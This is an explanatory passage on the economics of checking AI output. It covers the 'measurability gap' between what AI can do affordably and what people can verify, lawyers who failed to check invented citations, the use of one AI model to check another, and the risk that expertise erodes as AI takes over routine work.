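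Companies also have to want the checks. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, predict that unverified use will grow as AI gets cheaper. In their model, a task is worth automating when AI can do it for less than a person's wage, and worth checking when the check costs less than the firm is willing to pay for safety. They define the measurability gap as

$$\Delta m = m_A - m_H$$

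where $m_A$ is the share of tasks that AI can do affordably and $m_H$ the share that people can check affordably. Computing power keeps raising $m_A$, while scarce human time and expertise limit $m_H$.

If people can afford to check only six of ten equally important tasks, and AI can do four of the ten affordably, people may be able to check all four. If AI improves and can do nine, at least three will be too expensive to check. A firm may use AI for them anyway, because it keeps the savings while customers and the public bear part of the harm from errors. Lawyers have the same incentive when the fine for a false citation is smaller than the loss the citation causes everyone else.

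Court cases suggest that the model overestimates how often people will do easy checks. In the model, firms verify AI work when doing so is worth it, but the lawyers in Withers skipped lookups that would have taken minutes, so making checks easier wouldn't have been enough for them.

The model may overestimate how much checking has to cost. It ties the cost of verification to how long it takes for the truth to come out, which makes sense for a business investment but not for a citation. An invented case might go unnoticed for years, but checking whether it exists takes two minutes. Better tools can also speed up checks, as the highlighting in Los Angeles did. Catalini and colleagues recommend investing in such tools and making firms liable for harm.

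They warn against having AI check AI, because two models may share blind spots. Gorbett and Jana's results partly support using a checker from a different developer. On the general knowledge test, such a checker could be useful even when it was no larger than the model it checked. Because the models tested were small, the results can't show whether two leading models trained on much the same text would also make different mistakes.

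Catalini and colleagues' most troubling prediction is that if AI takes over routine work, fewer people will gain the expertise to check AI's output, because experts learn by doing that work. They cite a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI. The fall may have other causes, and AI could also help people practise. But a junior lawyer who never reads the cases behind a brief will have trouble noticing ten years later when an AI misreads one.
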